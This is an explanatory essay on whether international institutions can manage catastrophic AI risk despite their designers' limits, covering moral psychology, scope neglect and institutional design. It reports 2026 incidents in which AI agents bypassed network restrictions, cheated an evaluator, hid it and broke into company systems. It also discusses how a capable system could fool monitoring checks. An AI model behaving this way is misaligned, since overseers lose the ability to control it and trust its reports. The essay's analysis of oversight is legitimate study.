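# Can International Institutions Manage Catastrophic AI Risk, Given the Limits of the People Who Design Them?

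## What would it mean for an international institution to manage catastrophic AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Many people, including the heads of leading AI companies, want states to set up an international agency to reduce this risk. The agency would write rules for the most capable AI systems and check that companies and governments follow them. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). On 16 September 2026, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The next day, Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that inspects for chemical weapons, argued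 in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world had governed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

Some people doubt that such an agency would work, and one argument is that its designers will build their own limits into it. Judging that argument requires some idea of what the risk is and what international institutions can do in general.

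### The risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A single general-purpose system can write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out tasks on the internet. This year's leading system may look ordinary next year. For that reason, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led report with contributors from several continents, defines frontier AI by what systems can do and sets no fixed numerical threshold.

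A catastrophe could come from misuse, in which someone uses a capable AI system to do harm they could not do alone. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Models can also find software flaws, which defenders can patch but attackers can exploit. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, described in its preliminary report how a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

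AI can cause an accident without anyone intending harm. A system that runs part of a power grid or a hospital network could make a mistake, and because it acts on its own, people could notice too late.

The remaining route is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It concluded, based on evidence from before December 2025, that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this.

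Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) on cybersecurity problems. The agents bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

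In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the computer scientist and panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that people can lose control of an AI system if it has a goal they did not intend, is able to pursue that goal and operates where nothing stops it. He said all three conditions had now come together in a real system. The panel sets a lower bar than the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counting it as loss of control whenever humans cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A company that can stop its agents only nine times out of ten has lost control by the panel's definition, but under the report's stricter definition it has not done so unless a failure proves irreversible. The summer's events fit the panel's warning much better than the word "catastrophe", and the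 panel gave no probability for anything worse.

Others read the same events as ordinary corporate negligence. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objected that the panel had treated a failure of company oversight as a technical mystery and had pushed aside an existing tool, corporate liability. The objection has merit, and the panel partly concedes it, since the immediate lesson it drew was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. But liability works through national courts after harm has occurred, which is of little use in a catastrophe. The panel suggested that keeping AI safe may no longer be a job for companies alone, and that states may need to treat it as part of their shared security. Two days after the panel published, the UN Security Council met on AI and international security.

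The World Internet Conference report also lists "catastrophic and existential risks", including loss of control. It names misuse and crime, false information, and failures of critical systems as today's most pressing concerns because they already do considerable harm. For catastrophic risks, whose triggers nobody yet understands well, it calls for forward-looking assessment. The category therefore appears in both Chinese-led and UN work, but this is far from an agreement on how much to give up to reduce the risks.

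### How companies make frontier AI

Engineers train a frontier model rather than writing it line by line. Software feeds billions or trillions of examples through a large network of simple units, and whenever the network gets one wrong, the software slightly adjusts the numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections between units. When training ends, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model.

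Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A single chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second, about the peak speed of a good AI chip of recent years, would need some 3,000 years to do that many. A hundred thousand such chips would need about twelve days at full speed, but several weeks in practice because no data centre sustains that speed. A frontier training run therefore needs a very large building full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. The computing alone costs around $500 million, and estimates for the next generation run from $1 billion to $10 billion.

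A few companies and countries dominate the production of advanced AI. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and NVIDIA of the United States designs most of the ones used for AI. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, each holds at least 80% of its market. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private firms made 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. This concentration would help an international regulator, because it would have fewer companies and governments to deal with.

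Model weights are hard to control because anyone who holds the file can copy it. Some developers publish their weights for download, after which they cannot recall them or monitor their use, and users can remove the safeguards. Training also gets cheaper as researchers find more efficient methods. These cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year, though the data are compatible with anything from two to six. At a factor of three, a model that takes $500 million of computing to train today would take about $2 million in five years, and a rule that covers only enormous training runs would miss it. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, which measures of training compute don't capture.

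### What states create when they create an institution

An international institution starts with a document that sets out its job and powers. The document may be a treaty, which binds only the states that join it, or a mandate that an existing body such as the UN General Assembly adopts by vote. Member states make the main decisions and supply most of the budget, and a permanent staff, the secretariat, does the daily work. No world government can add to the institution's powers, so its inspectors can enter a building only if the states have given them the right to.

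The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a small, recent example. General Assembly resolution 79/325 created it in August 2025, and a UN office for digital technologies coordinates its secretariat. The panel says that its members serve in a personal capacity and that UN officials neither review nor approve its findings, which gives it real independence. But the states asked it only for reports, told it not to prescribe policy, excluded military AI from its remit, and gave it no inspectors. To reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in, the panel had to rely on what the two companies chose to disclose, an investigation by the outside evaluator METR, and published research.

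The IAEA, which began work in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It became the favourite model for an AI institution because AI, like nuclear technology, has large benefits and large dangers, and because it seems that inspectors could track advanced chips much as they track uranium and plutonium. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI called for a similar body for AI in 2023. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, found that nuclear models dominate the proposals that deal with global catastrophe.

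### Agree, detect, respond, adapt

Suppose the residents of an apartment block own their flats and have no landlord. One of them charges an e-bike battery in the stairwell, where a battery fire could kill everybody.

The owners must first agree to ban charging in the stairwell. States would likewise have to agree on limits on frontier AI, and many would be giving up something they want. The owners all accept that fire is a danger, but governments and experts still disagree about how large the dangers of AI are, as critics of the nuclear comparison point out in objections collected by Hatz.

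To detect violations, an international institution would have to check whether its rules are being followed, which arms controllers call verification. Critics doubt that inspectors could find AI as they find a reactor, because AI is software. Many governments also do not yet collect the information that detection would require. The World Internet Conference report assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

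When the evening patrol finds a cable, the owners must respond, perhaps with a fine or by cutting off the socket. This is difficult if the offender owns three quarters of the flats. It is also difficult if the offender is a lodger, whom the owners can reach only through the landlord who signed the rules. AI companies are in the lodger's position, since states would sign the agreement and private firms do most of the AI development.

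An international agency managing catastrophic AI risk has to change its rules as the technology changes, because rules written for today's systems may not cover next year's. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while states often take years to amend a treaty.

These tasks depend on one another. If nobody checks whether people follow a rule, compliance is in effect voluntary. If a patrol finds charging cables in the stairwell night after night and the owners do nothing, everyone learns that they can charge there without consequences.

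### How much is enough

Managing a risk here means lowering it substantially. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so an institution can reduce either. It cannot remove the risk, and nobody else can promise to. According to GDN Online, Bengio has said that science currently cannot guarantee that ever more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

A numerical example helps show what "substantially" has to mean. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. This is his personal estimate, and others would give a much lower one. Suppose the chance is 10% and an agency cuts it to 2%. By any sensible standard, that agency would have managed the risk, though not eliminated it. If the same odds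 recurred every decade for a century, the total chance of extinction would be about 65% without the agency and about 18% with it. An agency that does well for ten years and then decays has gained useful time but has not managed the risk.

### Seeing the danger, caring about it, and having reason to act

The designers of an institution are the politicians, diplomats, experts and company representatives who propose it, negotiate it and write its rules. Their limits can be cognitive, motivational or a matter of incentives, and people often confuse the three. In the stairwell example, one owner has a cognitive limit because he does not know that batteries catch fire, or knows it but cannot picture it. Another understands the danger but has a motivational limit because she cannot bring herself to care much about strangers on the upper floors. A third understands and cares, but she rents her flat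 to couriers who will leave if they have nowhere to charge their bikes, so her incentives favour the wrong act.

The AI companies of 2026 look a lot like the third owner. Within days of OpenAI releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Hubinger, whose estimate is more than 10%, works for a company in the same race. Both men must be well informed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the reasoning that keeps the race going when he said, as Axios reported, that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

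Stated concern, however, is weak evidence of real concern. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, noted that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. A person who cares but feels trapped can behave for years exactly like a person who only claims to care. One way to tell them apart is to change their incentives, for instance with a rule that binds every rival at once, and see who supports the rule when it is about to pass.

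The difference matters to anyone who wants a better agency because the two problems need different remedies. Evidence, vivid demonstrations and time to think may help a negotiator who cannot picture the harm. They will not help one who pictures it well but whose minister will dismiss her if she concedes ground to a rival state. She needs different instructions, and she will get them only if someone changes what the minister stands to lose.

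## Why think an institution inherits the limits of the people who design it?

The designers' limits argument holds that the moral cognition and incentives of an institution's designers limit how well the institution can manage a risk. Moral cognition here means the mental processes by which people judge right and wrong and come to care about outcomes. For example, a negotiator who cannot picture a catastrophe may write the same weak treaty as one who pictures it well but fears her minister.

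Alexander Hamilton put forward a mild form of the idea in 1788, while urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. He wrote that anything a collective body produces mixes its members' "errors and prejudices" with their good sense. In 1946 Fagley, in *World Government vs. World Community*, quoted the passage against people who wanted to turn the new United Nations quickly into a world government as the answer to the atomic bomb. Hamilton, by contrast, wanted New York to accept the Constitution despite its errors, because he thought it was the best that the country's situation and habits allowed.

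### Loyalty to the group

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) that groups behave more selfishly than their members do. A person can see that a neighbour needs help and give something up, but citizens seldom meet the foreigners their nation's policies affect. They make sacrifices out of loyalty to their nation, and its leaders use that loyalty to pursue national interests. A soldier may die unselfishly in a war his country is fighting for selfish reasons. Similarly, a diplomat who would personally give up a great deal to protect strangers from AI has the job of conceding as little as possible.

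Niebuhr applied this to plans for a world state in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949). He thought the planners wrongly assumed that people could create a government simply by deciding to, and that the government would then make its subjects into a community. In his view the community has to come first. Police can coerce only a small minority, so laws hold only where most people already accept them as roughly just, and no community of that kind spanned the world. He added that peoples had often united out of fear of a common enemy, but never out of fear of one another. By this reasoning, states are more likely to unite over AI if they all fear losing control of it, which is close to having a common enemy, than if they mainly fear each other's AI.

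Moore's *Niebuhr on the UN, Globalization, and the Potential for National Transcendence* (2020) reports that Niebuhr strongly supported the United Nations and valued the Security Council veto, which let the great powers cooperate where they agreed and blocked action where they did not. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) recounts that by about 1960 he and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau had concluded that nuclear weapons made a world state logically necessary. Niebuhr still thought a world state would be very hard to achieve.

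Some of his objections were practical, not moral. In *The Atomic Issue* (Niebuhr, 1945), he wrote that nobody could entrust the secret of the bomb to an international commission, because only a fraction of it was secret and scientists had known the underlying principles for decades. Facts like these can defeat an institution however good its designers are, so they should not count as evidence that institutions inherit their designers' limits.

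The philosopher Susanne Langer drew a more hopeful lesson from the same mismatch between narrow loyalties and a connected world. In *World Law and World Reform* (1951), Langer wrote that trade had outgrown every government and that no world law protected people's claims to goods beyond their borders, so governments had made it their main job to press those claims for their own citizens. If she was right, some of what looks like tribal feeling comes from the absence of law, and building that law may also change the feeling. Niebuhr would have said that the feeling had to change first.

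### Harms too large to feel

The German philosopher Günther Anders argued in *Theses for the Atomic Age* (1962) that people can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine. He thought a person can grieve for one victim, perhaps for ten, but feels nothing stronger for a hundred thousand. Since such feelings help keep people from doing harm, this restraint fails when the harm is largest. Experimenters have since studied a related effect called scope neglect, in which concern grows little or not at all as the number of people harmed grows. Anders did not think the limits of the imagination were fixed, and he wanted people to stretch them deliberately.

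*The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, explains why societies fail to learn about rare disasters. In the more familiar tragedy of the commons, herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding another cow. But they can watch the grass thin year by year, and many communities have learned to set limits. People have no such experience to learn from when a disaster has never happened. They judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they recall an example, and they have no example to recall. They also go numb at the thought of mass death. The threat of punishment fails too, because a large enough catastrophe would destroy the courts and anyone who might sue.

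Wiener also noticed that experts tend to worry about such risks more than the public does, while the public usually worries more about vivid, familiar dangers. This counts against the argument from designers' limits, because designers include experts, and a drafting committee may well see a danger better than the average citizen. AI is also less unfamiliar than an asteroid strike, and the Hugging Face break-in gave officials an example to recall.

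### A morality for small groups

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu supplied the evolutionary part of the argument in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They think human morality evolved because it helped small groups cooperate and so compete with other groups. Technology now lets people affect the whole world and the distant future, but their moral feelings have not kept up.

*Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017) lists tendencies it describes as hard-wired, meaning genetically based and hard to change by upbringing or argument. People, it says, care most about family and friends. They care more about a sufferer in front of them than about "statistical" victims, and their sympathy does not grow in proportion to the number who suffer. They care more about the near future than the far future, and feel less responsible for harm they fail to prevent than for harm they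 cause. Nearly all of these tendencies weaken concern about a possible AI catastrophe. Its victims cannot yet be identified, nobody can say when it would happen, and an official who accepts a weak inspection clause will feel that she has merely failed to prevent harm.

Persson and Savulescu also hold that harming is easier than helping, a claim they defended in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). Almost any driver could kill a dozen pedestrians, but very few will ever have the chance to save a dozen people. Better technology widens this gap because it puts large harms within reach of more people. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a hundred million would destroy a city if they could. If a thousand people have the means, the chance that at least one of them would do it is about 1 in 100,000. If a hundred million people have the means, the chance rises to about 63%, even though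 nobody's morals have worsened.

Doing good on a large scale depends on organisation much more than doing harm does, which is why the asymmetry between them is relevant to institutions. Critics doubt the asymmetry because a vaccine can save more people than any bomb has killed. But thousands of people have to cooperate to make and deliver that vaccine, while a handful might be enough to release a disease.

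Persson and Savulescu then extend their argument from psychology to politics. They say that treaties that would solve climate change or world poverty are easy to imagine, and that UN negotiators have had some before them for decades. States have not carried them out because people in rich and newly rich countries are unwilling to give up enough for others. Even if institutions could make people behave well whatever they feel, Persson and Savulescu argue, voters in a democracy would first have to elect the politicians who propose such institutions.

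Their examples of foreign aid and emissions cuts mostly involve helping other people, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill the voters themselves, possibly quite soon. A shortage of altruism matters much less for AI, because self-interest is reason enough to want a working agency. But people still respond weakly to numbers, abstractions and the future, even when their own interests are at stake.

### The argument in steps

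Put together, these ideas give an argument with five premises:

1. People's moral concern responds strongly to harms that are near, familiar and suffered by their own group, and weakly to harms that are large, rare and unfamiliar.
2. Catastrophic AI risk is large, unfamiliar and so far without precedent.
3. The designers of an international institution are people of this kind, and most of them answer to a state or company whose interests are narrower than humanity's.
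4. The designers choose the institution's rules, powers and budget, and in doing so they pass their limits on to it.
5. Anyone who later tries to correct the institution has the same limits, and so cannot lift it above them.

The strong version of the argument, that no institution can overcome its designers' limits, works only if all five premises hold without exception. If a few influential designers see the danger clearly, or if some of the designers' limits don't carry over into the rules, the institution may turn out better than its designers.

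Even the strong version does not establish that an AI agency must fail. That conclusion needs a further premise, that managing the risk takes more than limited people can supply, and none of the five premises shows this. An agency with all the faults of its founders could still lower the risk substantially.

The weak version concludes that designers' limits produce predictable defects, which good design can reduce. Likely defects include too little money for dangers that nobody has yet seen and exemptions for the members with the most to lose. This version drops the fifth premise, treats the first, third and fourth as tendencies, and adds the assumption that somebody will notice the defects and be able to fix them.

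The list does not include evolution. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* (2021) points out that what ultimately matters in a moral debate is whether a disposition is undesirable and whether people can change it, and that its origin is a separate question. A defender of the strong version may still want the evolutionary story, since it is a reason to think that the limits will not change. Few of the writers above would defend that version, though. Niebuhr backed the UN, Anders believed in training the imagination, and Persson and Savulescu call their proposal "cautious" and want better institutions as well as better people.

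### Could limited people choose a cure?

Persson and Savulescu propose moral enhancement, which means making people more altruistic and fair. They would use education, social reform and, if researchers can find one, a drug or other biomedical method. No such drug exists. They mention oxytocin, a hormone that can make people more trusting and cooperative, but its benefits tend not to extend beyond a person's own group.

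Alexander Andersson, then a master's student in Gothenburg, argued in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable* (2014) that the plan was circular. He thought such a large project would need a worldwide institution to run it. If people write that institution's policies before they are enhanced, the policies will reflect their moral defects. If enhancement starts first, someone still has to supervise it, and the supervisors will have the same defects. Persson and Savulescu could avoid the objection by dropping the claim that people are morally deficient, but then nobody would need the enhancement. The fifth premise is Andersson's objection applied to an AI agency instead of the drug.

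In a comment on Andersson's post, the philosopher Owen Schaefer replied that people are fallible rather than bad. They may judge well most of the time and fail only occasionally, with catastrophic results, and they can use their good judgement to guard against those failures. Andersson responded that problems like racism and global poverty come from systematic faults, noting that a racist is probably not racist only occasionally.

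Andersson has the stronger argument on this point, and an example shows why it matters for committees. Suppose each of 100 officials estimates a danger on a scale from 0 to 100. Each is typically off by 20 points in a random direction, and all of them also guess 10 points too low. Averaging their estimates shrinks the random error to about 2 points, but the shared underestimate stays at 10, no matter how many members the committee adds.

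Persson and Savulescu concede part of the objection in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* (2019). They admit they cannot satisfactorily solve a "boot-strapping problem", which is that morally imperfect people would have to discover the right methods of moral enhancement and apply them properly. They add that every means of moral improvement faces this problem, and that success in the first steps makes further success more likely.

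They have another reply, which they gave to a similar charge by Stefan Schlag in *Biomedical moral enhancement* (2017). People can be motivated enough to decide in advance on something they would not do in the heat of the moment. Someone may realize, when calm, that she ought to fly less but will book a flight anyway when the holidays come. She can take steps now to strengthen her resolve then. Precommitment means binding oneself now to a later action so that temptation or panic cannot easily change it. States could do something similar by agreeing on inspection powers before any of them has a secret project it wants to protect.

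Precommitment can help, but a resolution to fly less is easy to break, and a state can leave a treaty it has signed, so it works only if backing out has serious consequences. It also depends on having seen the danger clearly in a calm moment, so it doesn't help an official who has never been able to picture the danger.

In any case, the regress must stop somewhere, or it would rule out things that have plainly happened. Legislatures full of prejudiced men abolished slavery, and schools run by imperfect adults have produced pupils with better views than their teachers. So limited people can correct institutions, and the fifth premise is false as it stands. But they may correct them too slowly. If each round of reform removes a third of an agency's remaining defects, about 13% are left after five rounds. That is a decent record if each round takes a year, but amending a treaty can easily take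 ten, and five such rounds would take half a century while the technology changes every year.

### How far moral concern can stretch

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell dispute the first premise. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they accept that evolution shaped morality but deny that it set fixed limits on it. They compare hostility to outsiders to the armour that some species of water flea grow only if they detect chemical traces of a predator. They think this hostility likewise develops where people meet signs of danger from other groups, such as violence, disease or competition for scarce resources. Where life is safe and prosperous, concern for outsiders can grow, and they count the modern human rights movement as a result. They also argue that institutions can get people to treat foreigners as equals without making anyone love them.

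Persson and Savulescu reply that people can stop being hostile to outsiders without coming to care about them. A group that no longer fears its neighbours may trade with those who have something to offer and remain indifferent to the rest. They also distrust official morality as a measure of progress, since few rich democracies have met the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. And they point out that the water-flea model doesn't account for several limits. Outside threats don't explain why people neglect their own old age, or why a million victims don't move them a million times more than one does.

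The last of these objections is the most damaging. The others matter less for an AI agency than for world poverty, because self-interested governments can still agree on rules that protect them all. Buchanan and Powell give good reason to think that people can come to care about a wider circle of others, but much less reason to think that anyone will come to feel the significance of large numbers.

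If threats from outside narrow people's concern, as Buchanan and Powell suggest, then an AI race between rival powers is close to the worst setting in which to design a global institution. A minister who says that his country cannot pause because the other side won't is responding to the kind of cue they describe. Designers would do better to settle what they can when tensions ease.

History offers some support for the idea that institutions can produce the thaw. A commenter on Andersson's post gave the example of France and Germany, which fought three major wars in seventy years and then tied their economies together. Their governments began doing so in the early 1950s, well before the two peoples trusted each other, which fits Langer's account better than Niebuhr's. But both countries also had American troops on their soil and faced the Soviet Union, the common enemy that Niebuhr thought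 necessary. It is hard to say how much of the peace came from the economic ties and how much from the common enemy.

### Doing together what nobody could do alone

The fourth premise, that designers pass their limits on to the institution, looks weakest when we consider ordinary institutions that work. Double-entry bookkeeping is about the simplest example. A clerk records every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another, so the two columns must have the same total. If she writes 450 instead of 540 on one side, the totals differ by 90 and someone looks for the mistake. The method makes one kind of carelessness easy to see without making the clerk any more careful or honest.

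Courts deal with bias in a similar way. Few people can judge their own quarrel fairly, so the law gives each side an openly partial advocate and leaves the decision to a judge with no stake in the result. In peer review, a scientist's rivals, who would be glad to find a mistake, read the work before a journal publishes it. Both methods use one person's faults to counter another's, so they don't depend on finding better people.

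These methods miss some problems. Balancing the books won't reveal a payment that nobody entered. Reviewers overlook errors that their whole field makes, and a judge whose salary depends on one of the parties can't be trusted to be impartial. All these methods rely on differences between people, so they catch mistakes that only some people make. They miss weaknesses that every designer shares and interests common to everyone whose consent the institution needs.

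A procedure can sometimes correct even shared weaknesses, and scope neglect is a good candidate. No actuary feels a thousand deaths as a thousand times worse than one, but her tables still multiply correctly. A rule that requires an agency to rank dangers by expected deaths would correct for scope neglect in the same way. Its designers would need to understand the problem only while writing the rule. Others would then have to supply honest estimates, which for AI are largely guesswork, and follow the rule even when it becomes expensive.

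The campaign against smallpox shows how much such organisation can achieve. The commenter who mentioned France and Germany also noted that the disease killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, a number too large for anyone to feel, and that people then cooperated to wipe it out. Their success didn't require any change in human nature. But smallpox was an easier case than AI, because everyone knew what it looked like, no company made money from spreading it, and a country that got rid of it lost nothing to its rivals.

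### When the overseen are cleverer than the overseers

Everything so far assumes that people are overseeing other people. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed this too, and so presuppose what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Nobody examined the assumption because it had always held. It would not hold for a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything.

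Rost starts from the way states delegate. A parliament lets a central bank set interest rates even though the bankers know more about money than its members do. This is tolerable because the parliament can roughly follow what the bank is doing, judge the results and take the power back. A superintelligence in the bank's position could reverse this relationship, since it would understand the parliament far better than the parliament understood it. The system's track record would not solve the problem, because people can learn from a record only if they can judge the results for themselves.

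He then tests an imagined arrangement in which a superintelligence holds limited authority over people, using six requirements proposed by political theorists and AI safety researchers, including accountability and the power to correct or shut down whoever governs. It fails four. Rost thinks better design could address two of the failures, which concern keeping the system's authority within its proper scope and keeping the institution working under stress. He sees no way to fix the other two without new theory: citizens could not follow the system's reasons for its decisions, and they would have no effective way to contest its power. Under the theory of freedom he draws on, the lack of any effective way to contest that power is domination even if the system never misuses it.

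An international AI agency would differ in that people would do the governing, but Rost's point about monitoring still applies. He finds that checks that are independent in ordinary institutions begin to fail together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to understand what they are overseeing. Suppose an agency runs three separate checks on a model, and each check misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the checks are independent, all three will miss a dangerous model once in a thousand cases. But if all three rely on the same experts' understanding of the model, a model that can fool those experts will get past all three about as often as it gets past one.

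How much this matters depends on what the agency tries to do. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre or question engineers about a planned training run even if AI is much cleverer than they are. It is harder for the agency to judge whether a system much cleverer than its inspectors is safe to run. People did find out that OpenAI's agents had cheated their evaluator, but if a system could hide things better than people can search for them, an agency would be in the same trouble as any other even if its designers and staff had no moral failings.

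## Do the biases found in experiments hold for officials and experts?

The designers' limits argument starts from the claim that people respond weakly to harms that are large, rare and unfamiliar. Psychologists have tested parts of this claim, mostly on students and online survey participants. The argument applies to an AI agency only if the biases are real and also occur in officials and experts, about whom there is much less evidence.

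### Deaths, money and plain numbers

Participants in two of the experiments in *The Risks We Dread* rated how much they feared a disease that killed 10, 100 or 1,000 people. Fear rose by 1.2 points in one experiment and 1.8 in the other between 10 and 100 deaths, but barely changed between 100 and 1,000. Yet participants rated 1,000 as clearly bigger than 100 when the numbers stood alone, and they expected to be more upset at losing 1,000 euros than at losing 100.

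A brain-imaging study from July 2026, *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, found a similar difference in responses to lives and money. Twenty-five people lay in a scanner and read headlines about people in danger, from one person to tens of thousands, at home or abroad. Their brain responses to financial risks grew with the sum at stake. Responses to lives at home shrank as the numbers rose, while responses to lives abroad rose at first and then fell. The sample was small, and a weak brain response doesn't establish what someone would decide. But when participants said how much they would pay to help, they showed the same neglect of scale and preference for their own country.

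Psychic numbing is a related idea that the psychologist Paul Slovic has done much to spread. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) found that people felt most for a single child in need and also gave most to one. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) borrowed a principle from the study of the senses: a candle noticeably brightens a dark room but barely changes a sunlit one. They found that people similarly valued saving a given number of lives less when more lives were at risk. People would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000.

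This last result has not replicated well. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, in *Numbing or sensitization?*, tried to repeat two of the original studies. FORRT's replication database entry, *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, reports that three attempts at the first study failed and found the opposite effect, and it lists the overall outcome as mixed. It would therefore be unwise to base any argument about treaties on the candle effect. The simpler finding, that feeling levels off as deaths mount, is better supported.

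### How bad would extinction be?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction ends humanity's whole future. He expected most people to disagree.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 1,251 people in Britain a version of the question, replacing the wars with unspecified catastrophes. The smaller catastrophe killed 80% of people, so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, about 83% in the plain version, then said whether the gap was greater between no catastrophe and the smaller one, or between the smaller one and extinction. Anyone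 who chose the second gap counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Other participants, chosen at random, saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, people became sterile instead of dying. A third reminded participants that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. A fourth described that future as long and wonderful. Schubert and colleagues then repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans and parts of it with two smaller groups: Oxford students, and people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

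| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The low figures in the top row replicated in every sample of ordinary people, and so did the effect of describing a wonderful future. The reminder and zebra versions also had an effect in both countries. The result for the sterility version did not quite replicate, since the American rise from 19% to 29% fell just short of statistical significance. The same team ran all these replications.

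A low figure in the top row is not necessarily a mistake, because someone who cares only about people now alive could reason that the first gap covers 80% of them and the second only 20%. The reminder is better evidence of a limit, because it doubled the share even though it contained only what participants could have worked out for themselves. Many of them had apparently not thought about the future at all, which is easier to fix than a settled view that the future doesn't count.

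This may not matter much to an AI agency, though. A negotiator who thinks that losing 80% of humanity is nearly as bad as losing everyone has ample reason to prevent both. How much she will give up to prevent them matters more, and people's priorities seem harder to change than their judgements of how bad an outcome is.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 251 Americans to rank eight public issues. Preventing extinction came sixth, behind law and order and ahead of transport and car crashes. Yet the median participant put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 5%, which means 400 million expected deaths among the roughly eight billion people alive. In another of their surveys, which didn't make people choose between issues, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest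 priority.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. They then tried to change people's minds. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a threat to a single city of a million people, which made the larger stakes of extinction easier to see. Their median threshold was 9.5%, against 20% for the others, but they gave extinction no more priority over healthcare or education. In another experiment, people took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. The lesson didn't change their thresholds or priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%, so if anything it made extinction look less urgent.

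Some participants may simply have doubted that money would help much. Most said society could reduce the risk, but Coleman and colleagues didn't ask by how much. Even so, the results weaken the hope that a good briefing will make a minister concede more.

### Do officials do better?

Writers on policy often assume that officials have the same biases as everyone else. In *Cognitive bias and how to improve sustainable decision making*, for instance, Korteling, Paradies and Sassen-van Meer (2023) acknowledged that biases may vary with people's roles but chose not to distinguish citizens from politicians and policymakers.

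Toma and Bell (2022) tested officials directly in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*. OES, a US government evaluation office, invited 1,469 federal employees to take a survey, and 191 from 22 agencies responded. They said how much they would pay for imaginary government programmes that differed in how many people they reached, how long the benefits lasted and what kind of result they produced.

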